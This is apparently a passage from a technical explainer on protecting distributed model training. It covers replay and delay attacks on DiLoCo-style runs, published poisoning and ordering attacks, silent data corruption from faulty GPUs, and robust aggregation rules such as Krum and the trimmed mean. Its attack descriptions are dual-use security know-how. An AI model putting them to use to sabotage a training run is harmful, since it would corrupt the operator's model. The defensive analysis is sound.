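| Shard, the part of the weights the update covers | Swap two shards of equal size, so that the values reach the wrong weights |
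| Phase of the all-reduce | Pass off a partial sum as the finished total |

The attempt counter is easy to forget. When the OPT-175B team returned to a checkpoint after a loss spike, the run repeated step numbers it had already used, so updates from the abandoned attempt would have matched the new ones on every field except the attempt counter.

The receiver then accepts one update for each site and shard in a round. With four sites and 24 shards, it tracks 96 entries. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the tag should also cover the token and step counts that determine each learner's weight in the merge.

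The messages in Decoupled DiLoCo already contain much of this information. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each one includes a vector clock, which lists the latest step its sender knows of for every worker. The system uses these clocks to coordinate checkpoints and reproduce runs. They would stop an attacker only if the tag covered the clock and the syncer refused old values.

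A freshness check also has to allow for legitimate replays. When a Decoupled DiLoCo run resumes from a checkpoint, the syncer reprocesses saved messages because the run could otherwise deadlock. A strict check would reject these messages because they belong to an earlier attempt, so the syncer needs another way to authenticate them, such as a signature on the whole checkpoint.

### A replay in low-communication training

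With DiLoCo's outer settings, each averaged pseudo-gradient Δ eventually moves the weights by 0.7Δ/(1 − 0.9) = 7Δ, because momentum keeps applying it in later rounds. This assumes that later pseudo-gradients don't change in response. An attacker who replays a whole round's updates doubles the movement to 14Δ. If the attacker replays just one of the four sites' pseudo-gradients in place of that site's next one, the replayed pseudo-gradient's total effect rises from 1.75 to 3.5 times its own length, and the site's new work is lost.

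In practice, later honest updates do adjust to the replay, because the sites start their next round from the shifted weights, so a single replay soon after the original may do little harm. Replaying an old pseudo-gradient is more dangerous. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which makes honest updates shorter, so an update from early in the run can be much longer than the honest ones near its end. A limit on update length would catch that.

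An attacker could also replay the same pseudo-gradient every round. In the simplest case, the weights then settle where the other three sites' pseudo-gradients cancel the replayed one, each pointing the opposite way with a third of its length. The model stays away from its best weights while the replay continues.

Replay affects Decoupled DiLoCo differently because learners send weights, and the syncer computes how they differ from the shared weights. A replayed copy of old weights therefore pulls the model backward. With DiLoCo's outer settings and a plain average of four sites, one replayed copy would eventually move the model back by 1.75 times the distance it had moved since the attacker recorded that copy. If training had been advancing steadily, replaying weights from ten rounds earlier would undo more than 17 rounds of progress, again assuming nothing else responded.

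### What a late update does

Checking a message's authentication tag cannot reveal that someone delayed the message, because the delay doesn't change its contents. If the run waits for every site, the delay only slows training. If the run continues and applies the update later, the update will have been computed from weights the model no longer has.

For a smooth loss function there is a limit to the resulting error. A loss F is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two sets of weights. Suppose a site computes a gradient at the weights wₜ₋ₛ, and the run applies it s steps later, at wₜ. Then

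‖∇F(wₜ) − ∇F(wₜ₋ₛ)‖ ≤ L‖wₜ − wₜ₋ₛ‖ ≤ L × s × d,

where d is the length of the longest step in between. The error therefore depends on how far the weights have moved, not on how many seconds have passed.

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step is η times as long as the gradient. If the gradient's length stays roughly constant, the error is at most ηLs times that length. When s is below 1/(ηL), the error is shorter than the gradient, so the late gradient still points less than 90 degrees away from the correct one. With ηL = 0.1, an update could be almost ten steps late and still reduce the loss if the step is small enough.

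For language models, the bound is only a guide, because L is unknown and changes during training. The bound also covers a single gradient, whereas a pseudo-gradient comes from hundreds of local steps, over which a small initial difference can grow.

### Choosing who arrives late

If a training run doesn't wait for every participant's update, an attacker who can only slow a link gains some control over whose updates count. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the degree of control depends on the grace window, which lasted up to one training step in most of the paper's experiments.

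In the running example, where steps take ten seconds, an attacker would have to delay a site's report by about ten seconds to keep it out of a merge. That is about 2,000 times the normal travel time over 1,000 kilometers, so anyone monitoring arrival times would notice. The syncer, however, treats the site as an ordinary straggler and continues. A constant delay may not be enough, because learners report after every step and an old report could arrive in time for a later merge.

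If the attacker lets traffic to the site through, the site loses its work because the newly merged fragment overwrites its own version, and its token count for that fragment returns to zero. The site keeps computing and looks healthy but contributes nothing. If it holds data that the other sites lack, such as most of the text in one language, the model learns little from that data.

The attacker can also shrink the grace window for everybody. The syncer sets the window to at most a fixed share of the slack:

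slack = 2 × (time for one step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize).

If each step takes ten seconds, the slack disappears once reaching the quorum and synchronizing take a total of 20 seconds. Slowing the syncer's own connection could cause this without delaying any particular report.

The team measured what happens without the window, but did not test an attack. It trained a two-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of variation in speed.

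| Arrival rule | Share of time spent on useful work | Text benchmarks | Vision benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Closing the window would make a run more like the one in the middle row, where vision scores fell by almost a third. The comparison is only a rough guide to an attack, because the syncer in that row also synchronized much more often, usually with one learner at a time. Random absences did no visible harm to a five-billion-parameter model, which averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks both without failures and with simulated failures at the rate expected of 1.2 million chips. But an attacker can exclude the same learner every time, while random failures affect all learners about equally.

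Delay is most dangerous when the attacker also controls a site. If one of four sites is Byzantine and the attacker delays two honest ones, the Byzantine site supplies half of the average. If the attacker delays all three honest sites and the syncer needs only one report, the Byzantine site alone determines the merged fragment. No aggregation rule can help in that case, because the syncer has no other update to compare with the Byzantine one.

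### Evidence from attacks on timing and order

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed in *Game of Threads* (2020) that timing alone can corrupt training. They studied programs in which many threads on one machine update shared weights without waiting for each other. A malicious operating system could not read or change the protected computation, but it could decide when each thread ran. The attacker could lower a small image classifier's accuracy or bias it toward a chosen label by pausing a thread that had computed a gradient and releasing it later.

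In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues attacked training by changing only the order in which the model received its examples, for instance from low loss to high. In the worst cases, an image classifier that would normally have reached about 90% accuracy ended near 10.6%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

Both attackers had much finer control than someone on a link between sites. The link carries the combined result of many examples, so an attacker there cannot reorder those examples. If the sites wait for each other and average their updates, the order of arrival does not matter, because reordering a sum changes only the rounding. The attacks are a closer match for asynchronous runs, in which a late update is applied to weights that have changed since it was computed.

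*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on semi-asynchronous federated learning, in which a server combines, at regular intervals, whatever updates have arrived. The attacker controls participants rather than the network, and exploits the fact that honest updates differ a great deal because participants start from different versions of the model. The attacker first trains a model to give wrong answers. It then trains each malicious participant's model to imitate that one while keeping its error on ordinary data low, and scales the result so that it is no further from the shared model than an honest but very stale model would be.

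Pang and colleagues simulated 60 participants, 20% of them malicious, with updates up to six rounds stale. On a dataset of small clothing images, the model reached about 89% accuracy without an attack. The attack lowered this by 13 to 59 percentage points, depending on which of eight defenses the server used. On road signs, accuracy fell by 11 to 24 points. These figures are for evenly distributed data. Allowing greater staleness increased the damage, because the added variation made malicious updates harder to detect.

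The attacker also had an advantage in speed, because malicious participants skipped honest training and sent an update every round, while honest ones took between one and six rounds. If the malicious participants came evenly from all speed groups, they would supply about 38% of the updates in a typical round, despite being only 20% of the participants. A defense configured for 20% malicious updates would therefore face almost twice that share.

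### Defenses for runs that do not wait

The simplest defense against stale updates is to give them less weight, commonly in inverse proportion to their staleness. This reduces the error from late updates but also reduces the influence of honest sites that are slow or under attack. In Pang and colleagues' setup, such weights would raise the malicious participants' share from 38% to about half, because their updates were always the freshest.

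Kardam (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) combines staleness weights with two filters. The first, which relies on smoothness, divides the change in a participant's gradient by the distance the weights have moved, and rejects the gradient if the ratio is unusually high. The second limits how often the server accepts updates from the same few participants, so a fast attacker cannot flood the run. Kardam tolerates fewer than a third of the participants being Byzantine.

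The filters also reject some honest updates, which slows training. The smoothness filter checks how fast a gradient changes but not which way it points, so a site that always sends −g passes as easily as one that sends g. The frequency limit also lets an attacker stall the run by blocking enough honest sites, though this is better than letting the remaining site take over.

Zeno++, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2020), checks the direction of each update. The server keeps a small set of trusted data and accepts an update only if it estimates that the update will reduce the loss on that data. This works even if most participants are Byzantine. A company training its own model has trusted data, but its server would need accelerators to compute gradients for a trillion parameters, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer runs on ordinary processors. A backdoor can also pass the test, because it changes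 nothing on data without the trigger. AFLGuard, one of the defenses Pang and colleagues tested, also uses trusted data as a reference, but their attack still lowered accuracy on the clothing images by 18 points.

BASGD (Yang and Li, 2021) works without trusted data. The server assigns participants to buffers and averages the updates within each one. Once every buffer contains an update, the server combines the averages with a robust rule such as the median. To outvote one Byzantine site, it needs at least three buffers. With four sites and three buffers, two sites would share a buffer, and the run could proceed without one of those two but not without either of the others. An attacker who blocked a site with its own buffer would stall the run until the server reassigned the buffers. With four buffers, the server would have to wait for all four sites.

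All three methods come from experiments with models thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. They were also designed for settings where waiting slows training substantially, which is less of a problem for four sites using DiLoCo. If the sites exchange updates every 83 minutes, waiting an extra minute for a late site lengthens that round by 1.2%. An operator could therefore set a generous deadline and pause the run if a site misses it, but then anyone who can cut a link could stop the training.

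An operator that prefers to continue can limit how many consecutive rounds the run may leave out the same site. Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer already logs which learners took part in each merge, so that engineers can reproduce a run exactly. If one site is missing from the logged merges far more often than its hardware failures explain, the operator has a reason to inspect the link.

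## Silent data corruption: wrong updates from faulty chips

An update can be wrong even if no attacker has tampered with it. In silent data corruption (SDC), hardware computes a wrong result without raising an error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an early case in which a faulty processor caused rows to go missing from a database. During training, a faulty accelerator can put wrong numbers into a gradient, which its site then sends to the other sites as a genuine update.

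### How a chip returns a wrong result

Data-center memory stores a few extra bits with each value, called an error-correcting code (ECC), that let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. The code protects values in storage, but arithmetic circuits have fewer built-in checks. If a defective circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product with a valid code. ECC can also miss errors in stored values. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance whose memory flipped a bit without triggering ECC.

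Some defects date from manufacturing, and others develop with use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy computation had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance until they made arithmetic errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, adds that the load of training can trigger "latent defects" in chips that would pass a factory stress test.

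A defective chip gives correct results most of the time. According to Meta (2025), its errors depend on the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and the chip's age. Lei and colleagues traced one GPU's fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the same multiplication 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only in certain ranges.

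Authentication doesn't catch these errors, because the site computes its authentication tag from numbers that are already wrong. The cluster then exchanges the corrupted gradients "as true values", in Meta's words. Network links detect most accidental changes in transit, which may be why Lei and colleagues saw no corruption caused by communication. In a ring all-reduce, though, the participants' chips also add up the partial sums, so a defective chip could corrupt a total even if every contribution was correct.

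### How often it happens

The two most cited figures come from developers' reports on their own models. Google's Gemini team estimated in December 2023 that an SDC event affected training every week or two. Meta reported in July 2024 that SDC had caused six unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. That was 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

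The Llama 3 figure counts only faults that stopped the run. Lei and colleagues looked for hidden faults by running a detector during ByteDance's training jobs. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident roughly every eight days.

These rates depend partly on how thoroughly each operator tests and replaces its chips. ByteDance's GPUs had passed strict stress tests before training. The detector found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed faulty GPUs. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the detector didn't cover.

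Meta reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. By comparison, engineers had reduced random bit flips, such as those from cosmic rays, to one per million. Meta's figure is a share of devices rather than a frequency, so it doesn't show how many errors each faulty device makes. If that share held for a run with 100,000 accelerators, about 100 would be faulty.

### What the wrong numbers look like

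To find out what kinds of wrong numbers a defect produces, Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU, cut down to two processor blocks, at the level of its logic gates. They fixed one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million simulator-hours. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and about 28,000 in a detected error or a hang, so nearly half the faults that affected a program were silent.

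These silent faults produced 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were NaN or infinite. Software that checks only for NaN and infinity would therefore miss nearly all the wrong values. It might still detect more than 1% of the faults, because one fault can corrupt many values and a single NaN is enough to raise an alarm.

Some of the zeros may come from the test setup. The programs' output memory started at zero, so a result that the chip failed to write also counted as a zero. Training software reuses its memory, so a failed write during training could leave an old number instead. The simulation also covered only one type of permanent defect and gives no estimate of how often such defects occur in real chips.

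### Training on real faulty machines

Real faulty hardware is hard to obtain because operators repair or remove it. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, using a compiler that made healthy machines agree to the last bit. Any difference therefore came from the faulty machine. They measured its effect at three levels:

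1. **Parts of a layer.** After each attention or feed-forward computation, they compared the two results and replaced the faulty machine's values with the correct ones. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from attention's forward pass were wrong. On most machines, the share was below two in 100,000, and three machines made no errors in this test. But some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than a trillion.
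2. **One training step.** They let errors build up during a step, compared the gradients and then restored the correct weights. The largest error in any gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm.
3. **A longer run.** They let errors accumulate across steps. In pre-training, the loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted apart.

This drift does not necessarily make the model worse. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, but once errors began, its weights drifted about as fast as those of machines with far more frequent faults. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss function then drives the paths apart. When they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. The answers from these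 models differed from the healthy machine's results no more than those of a model trained with the data in a different order.

In the one severe exception, a faulty machine's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset, and the finished model got every test question wrong. Similar jumps in the middle of other runs subsided as training continued.

Each of these models ran entirely on a faulty machine, whereas a large run averages a faulty machine's gradient with those of many healthy ones. A 5% error in one of 1,000 replicas would change the average by only about 0.005%, if all their gradients were similar. But the measurements slowed the machines and made errors less frequent. One machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues checked every part of a layer, but made them at every step under lighter checking.

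### Which errors fade and which last

The damage depends strongly on which bit is wrong. Training often uses the bfloat16 format, in which a number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its value. Flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero) from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. For bit 4, that is a factor of 65,536, so after averaging over 1,000 replicas the error would still be about 65 times the correct value. Flipping the bit from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor, which usually does less harm.

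Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions and restored them afterward, in about one of every ten training steps. Only flips in the exponent measurably raised the loss, and almost all the harmful ones occurred in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Flips in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss but had little lasting effect.

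The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. When faults affected one sensitive computation, a model with 60 million parameters reached a loss of 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten and 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred, compared with 4.30 without faults. At one in a thousand, the effect was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Even that rate is high compared with the incidents developers have reported, so these stress tests don't predict how much faults would harm real training runs.

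Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits were the least likely to flip in their simulation, so most hardware errors may affect the bits that matter least. The comparison with Altenbernd and colleagues is loose, because they altered the inputs to a calculation and Tung and colleagues examined the outputs.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of corrupting different parts of the model instead of different bits. The researchers trained two models of about 130 million parameters and, in 1% of steps, corrupted 100,000 values in the output of one part by flipping four random bits in each. They recorded the largest jump in the loss and the difference in loss that remained at the end of training.

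| Where the error occurred | Immediate effect on the loss | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: attention values, feed-forward layers | Large | Mostly faded |
| Forward pass: queries and keys | Small | Largest lasting damage in the forward pass |
| Forward pass: normalization | Large | Some lasting damage |
| Backward pass: most parts | Similar across parts | Lasting damage |

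A model compares numbers called queries and keys to determine which earlier words to attend to. An error in them rarely produces an abnormally large output, because softmax then converts the comparison scores into shares that add up to one. Instead, the model attends to the wrong words, which makes the resulting gradients slightly wrong. In the backward pass, the damage depends mostly on the size of the gradients. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so a random bit flip is more likely to enlarge them.

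Xia and colleagues found lasting harm from some forward errors, while Altenbernd and colleagues found almost none. The first experiment may have been more sensitive. Xia and colleagues corrupted many more values at once and could detect a change in the final loss of less than 0.001, which was too small to stand out in the other experiment.

In further tests on models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues injected a fault at almost every step. Training diverged when each fault corrupted 100,000 values, and even ten values per fault raised perplexity by 4.0 in the larger model and 5.4 in the smaller one. No real chip is known to fail like this, but the result shows that a few wrong values can do harm if they recur at almost every step.

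There is less evidence about large models. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study in *IEEE Micro* that used real faulty hardware, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable training was, and that NaNs occurred when training larger models. Lei and colleagues also show that a single incident made the loss and gradient norm jump in a production run on about 10,000 GPUs, so averaging over many replicas doesn't always hide a fault.

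In a DiLoCo run, the effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. Gradient clipping and AdamW limit the effect of a huge gradient during local training, but they don't protect against a pseudo-gradient that a chip miscalculates at the end of a round. Such errors should be rare, because computing a pseudo-gradient takes far less arithmetic than 500 training steps.

### Faulty chips as natural Byzantine participants

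A faulty chip counts as a Byzantine participant because it can send any value at any time, but unlike an attacker, it has no goal. A random error in a gradient with billions of entries is almost perpendicular to the correct gradient, so it adds noise without reversing training. If a fault replaced one site's whole update with zeros, the average across four sites would fall from g to 3g/4, whereas a malicious site could reduce it to g/2 by sending −g, which has the same norm as an honest update. A random fault is also extremely unlikely to create a backdoor, which needs a coordinated change to many weights.

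Errors from different faulty chips aren't coordinated. The defective GPUs at ByteDance failed in different circuits and operations. But a design flaw in a shared chip model or a bug in common software could still affect several sites at once. Lei and colleagues' detector caught a software bug that overwrote memory and looked like a hardware fault.

Checking for a fault can change how often it appears, even though a fault can't deliberately adapt to a defense. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the recording changed the timing of the computation. An operator who tests a chip under a lighter load than training may therefore wrongly conclude that it is healthy.

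Defenses proven to work against Byzantine participants also cover hardware faults in principle, provided no more than f participants are faulty at once. This condition is harder to meet when each participant is a whole site. Suppose each of the four sites in the running example has 25,000 accelerators, and incidents occur at the rate Lei and colleagues measured, one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Each site would then have about a 1.8% chance of an incident in an 83-minute DiLoCo round. If the sites failed independently, two or more would be affected in the same round about once a month, and a rule that tolerates one Byzantine site would lose its guarantee for that round. Most of these errors would probably be too small to matter, but under the proof a site counts as faulty however small its error is.

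Checks that take less computation may be enough for faults, because faults are not designed to evade detection. An operator can reject NaNs and infinities, limit the length of updates and recompute suspicious steps. Lei and colleagues' detector slowed production training by only 0.86%, and Xia and colleagues' protection added 1.65% to 6.76% overhead in their tests. However, these checks run on the training machines, so an attacker who controlled the host software could disable them or change the update afterward.

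### Telling a fault from an attack

If a wrong update has a valid tag, it went wrong before the sender computed the tag, but the cause could be a defective chip, malicious software or an ordinary bug. Engineers usually suspect a bug first. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a hardware error corrupted a token count, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. Finding the cause can take weeks.

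Repeating the training often leaves the cause unclear. ByteDance engineers restarted one run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, and they eventually found a defective GPU. If they had stopped after a clean run, they could not have told whether the fault was intermittent or an attacker had stopped interfering. The GPUs' own monitors would not have helped, because Zheng and colleagues found no difference between healthy and defective GPUs in error registers, clock frequencies or temperature limits.

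Some evidence does point to hardware. Each incident confirmed by Lei and colleagues recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. In one case, they traced a regular pattern of wrong values to a single faulty matrix unit. The other circuits in that part of the chip produced correct results from the same inputs.

However, a GPU may be faulty even if a replay doesn't reproduce the error. The defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study made errors in between 0.000001% and 100% of replays. At the lowest rate, an investigator would need about 100 million replays to expect one error. At ten seconds each, these would take about 32 years on the suspect GPU.

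Finding a defective chip does not rule out an attack either. An attacker with access to a machine already known to be unreliable could alter its updates and have the changes mistaken for hardware errors. Because errors depend on voltage and temperature, someone who controls a machine's power or cooling settings might even cause real faults, but could not easily choose which values those faults changed.

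## Robust aggregation rules: Krum, the trimmed mean and their relatives

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation whose result no f of the n participants can move very far. It needs each participant's update separately, which an ordinary ring all-reduce doesn't provide.

### What counts as robust

The ideal output is the mean of the honest updates, but the rule doesn't know which updates are honest. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define how close a rule has to come. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the updates, S any group of n − f of them, and x̄ the mean of that group. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every such group,

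‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group S).

The left side is the squared distance from the output to the group's mean. The right side is κ times the group's spread, meaning the average squared distance of its members from that mean. A smaller κ means a better guarantee. Because the inequality holds for every group of n − f updates, it holds for the honest ones, whichever they are. If all honest updates are identical, their spread is zero and the rule has to return that update.

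Allouah and colleagues show that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. Their argument works as follows for n = 7 and f = 1. Suppose six participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is false, the honest numbers have no spread, so the rule must output 0. If one of the zeros is false instead, the honest numbers are five zeros and a 1, with a mean of 1/6 and a spread of 5/36. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it still outputs 0. Its squared error is then 1/36, a fifth of the spread, so κ is at least 1/5. The bound grows as f approaches half of n, and at half no rule can work.

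The original definition was different. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest updates are independent random draws whose mean is the true gradient g, and called a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it met two conditions:

1. The average output E[F] points roughly the same way as g. Formally, the inner product of E[F] and g is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², for some angle α below 90 degrees.
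2. The output doesn't vary much more wildly than honest updates do. Formally, the honest updates' moments bound its second, third and fourth moments.

This older definition guarantees a useful direction, but whether a rule meets it depends on how noisy the gradients are. The 2023 definition applies to any set of updates, so researchers can work out κ for a rule without knowing anything about the training run. But it only limits the error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so if those updates differ greatly, an (f, κ)-robust rule's output can still point the wrong way.

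### Krum and Multi-Krum

A natural idea is to output the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two Byzantine participants can defeat this. One sends an update so far away that it drags the average of all the updates with it, and the other sends an update at that average, which then has the smallest total distance. Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant updates:

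1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

Krum can select a false update only if that update has n − f − 2 close neighbors. At most f − 1 of these can be false, so at least n − 2f − 1 are honest. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one Byzantine participant requires at least five participants in total. They left open whether this condition is necessary. Allouah and colleagues later proved that a slightly adapted Krum, which counts one more neighbor, is (f, κ)-robust whenever f is less than half of n.

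Krum uses one participant's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so with m = n − f it discards only f updates.

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues proposed a slower version that runs Krum, removes the vector it selects and repeats. They sketched a proof for large n, but left open whether it is enough to compute the scores once and take the m vectors with the best scores. Practitioners adopted this faster version anyway. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof for it in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

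### Rules that treat each coordinate separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values that participants sent for each weight. If f is less than half of n, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one at or above it, so false values can't push it outside the range of honest values. But each coordinate may come from a different participant, so the combined update may be one that nobody sent.

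The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values for each weight, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest. If the sorted values are v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ, the result is

(v_{f+1} + … + v_{n−f}) / (n − 2f).

Any false value that survives the trimming lies between honest values, so it can't do much harm in that coordinate. The trimmed mean also tolerates any f below half of n. It usually discards less of the honest sites' work than the median does because it averages n − 2f values, but it removes 2f values from each coordinate even when nobody is attacking.

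*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) first analyzed both rules for distributed training. It also studied a one-round version in which each participant trains alone to the end and the server takes the median of the finished models. For simple quadratic losses, this gave about the same error bound as taking the median at every step. This one-round version is the paper's closest match to low-communication training such as DiLoCo, although a language model's loss is far from quadratic.

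### The geometric median, Bulyan and centered clipping

The geometric median is the point y with the smallest total distance to all the updates, ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances instead, so a distant update affects it strongly. With unsquared distances, every update pulls on the result equally, however far away it is. The geometric median also tolerates any f below half of n, but it has no closed formula, so software has to approximate it in repeated steps.

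**Bulyan** combines selection with trimming. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced it in 2018 because distance-based rules such as Krum have a weakness: in a model with very many weights, an update can be close to the others overall and still be badly wrong in one coordinate. Bulyan works in two stages:

1. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
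2. For each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The second stage limits the error in each coordinate, but it greatly reduces the share of Byzantine participants that Bulyan can tolerate. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones, or seven to tolerate one.

**Centered clipping** starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull it away:

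v_new = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

The rule counts an update's difference from the guess v in full if its length is at most τ, and shortens any longer difference to τ. In one pass, f false updates can therefore contribute at most fτ/n to the shift in v. The rule can repeat the calculation with the new v.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced this rule and found that accuracy changed little when they varied τ from 0.1 to 1,000 and used between one and five passes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, point out that the 2020 paper's proof requires knowing in advance how noisy the gradients are and covers only runs in which fewer than about 10.3% of participants are Byzantine.

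### Seven updates in two dimensions

Suppose seven participants train a model with two weights, and one of them may be Byzantine (n = 7, f = 1). The six honest updates are A = (4, 4), B = (6, 0), C = (6, 2), D = (8, 6), E = (10, 4) and F = (14, 8). Their mean is (8, 4), and the best rule would return something close to it.

The seventh participant first sends G = (−104, −52), which is −13 times the honest mean. The coordinates then sum to 48 − 104 = −56 and 24 − 52 = −28, so the plain average of the seven gradients is (−8, −4), the negative of the honest mean.

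**Krum** scores each update by adding up its n − f − 2 = 4 smallest squared distances to the other updates. For example, C is at a squared distance of (6 − 4)² + (2 − 4)² = 8 from A, 4 from B, 20 from D, 20 from E and 100 from F. The four smallest add up to 52, which is C's score. The table gives all the scores, including those for a second case in which the seventh participant sends G = (5, 3).

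| Update | Smallest squared distances, G = (−104, −52) | Score | Smallest squared distances, G = (5, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4) | 8, 20, 20, 36 | 84 | 2, 8, 20, 20 | 50 |
| B (6, 0) | 4, 20, 32, 40 | 96 | 4, 10, 20, 32 | 66 |
| C (6, 2) | 4, 8, 20, 20 | **52** | 2, 4, 8, 20 | 34 |
| D (8, 6) | 8, 20, 20, 40 | 88 | 8, 18, 20, 20 | 66 |
| E (10, 4) | 8, 20, 32, 32 | 92 | 8, 20, 26, 32 | 86 |
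| F (14, 8) | 32, 40, 100, 116 | 288 | 32, 40, 100, 106 | 278 |
| G | 14,800, 14,804, 15,016, 15,908 | 60,528 | 2, 2, 10, 18 | **32** |

When G is far from the others, Krum returns C = (6, 2). Multi-Krum with m = 6 drops only G, which has by far the highest score, and returns the honest mean exactly.

**The median** sorts the seven values of each coordinate and takes the fourth. The first coordinates are −104, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 14, which gives 6. The second coordinates are −52, 0, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8, which gives 4. The result is (6, 4), which no participant sent.

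**The trimmed mean** drops the lowest and highest values from the same lists and averages the rest. The first coordinate is (4 + 6 + 6 + 8 + 10)/5 = 6.8 and the second is (0 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 6)/5 = 3.2.

Suppose the seventh participant instead sends G = (5, 3), which lies among the honest updates. The plain average is (53/7, 27/7), or about (7.57, 3.86). Krum picks G because it has the lowest score. Multi-Krum drops F, an honest update with an unusually high score, and averages G with the other five.

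The first coordinates are now 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 14, and the second coordinates are 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The median therefore stays at (6, 4). The trimmed mean is (35/5, 19/5), or (7, 3.8).

| Rule | Result, G far out | Distance from honest mean | Result, G close | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−8, −4) | 17.9 | (7.57, 3.86) | 0.45 |
| Krum | (6, 2) | 2.8 | (5, 3) | 3.2 |
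| Multi-Krum, m = 6 | (8, 4) | 0 | (6.5, 3.17) | 1.7 |
| Median | (6, 4) | 2.0 | (6, 4) | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (6.8, 3.2) | 1.4 | (7, 3.8) | 1.0 |

Every robust rule greatly limits the damage from the distant bad update, but the plain average is the most accurate when the bad update is close to the honest ones. Krum and Multi-Krum do worse against the close update than against the distant one. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their updates close to the honest ones.

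With so few participants, small differences in the rule can also affect the result. If Krum counted one more neighbor, as in Allouah and colleagues' version, D and E would tie for the lowest score in the first case, and C would narrowly beat G in the second.

### How strong the guarantees are

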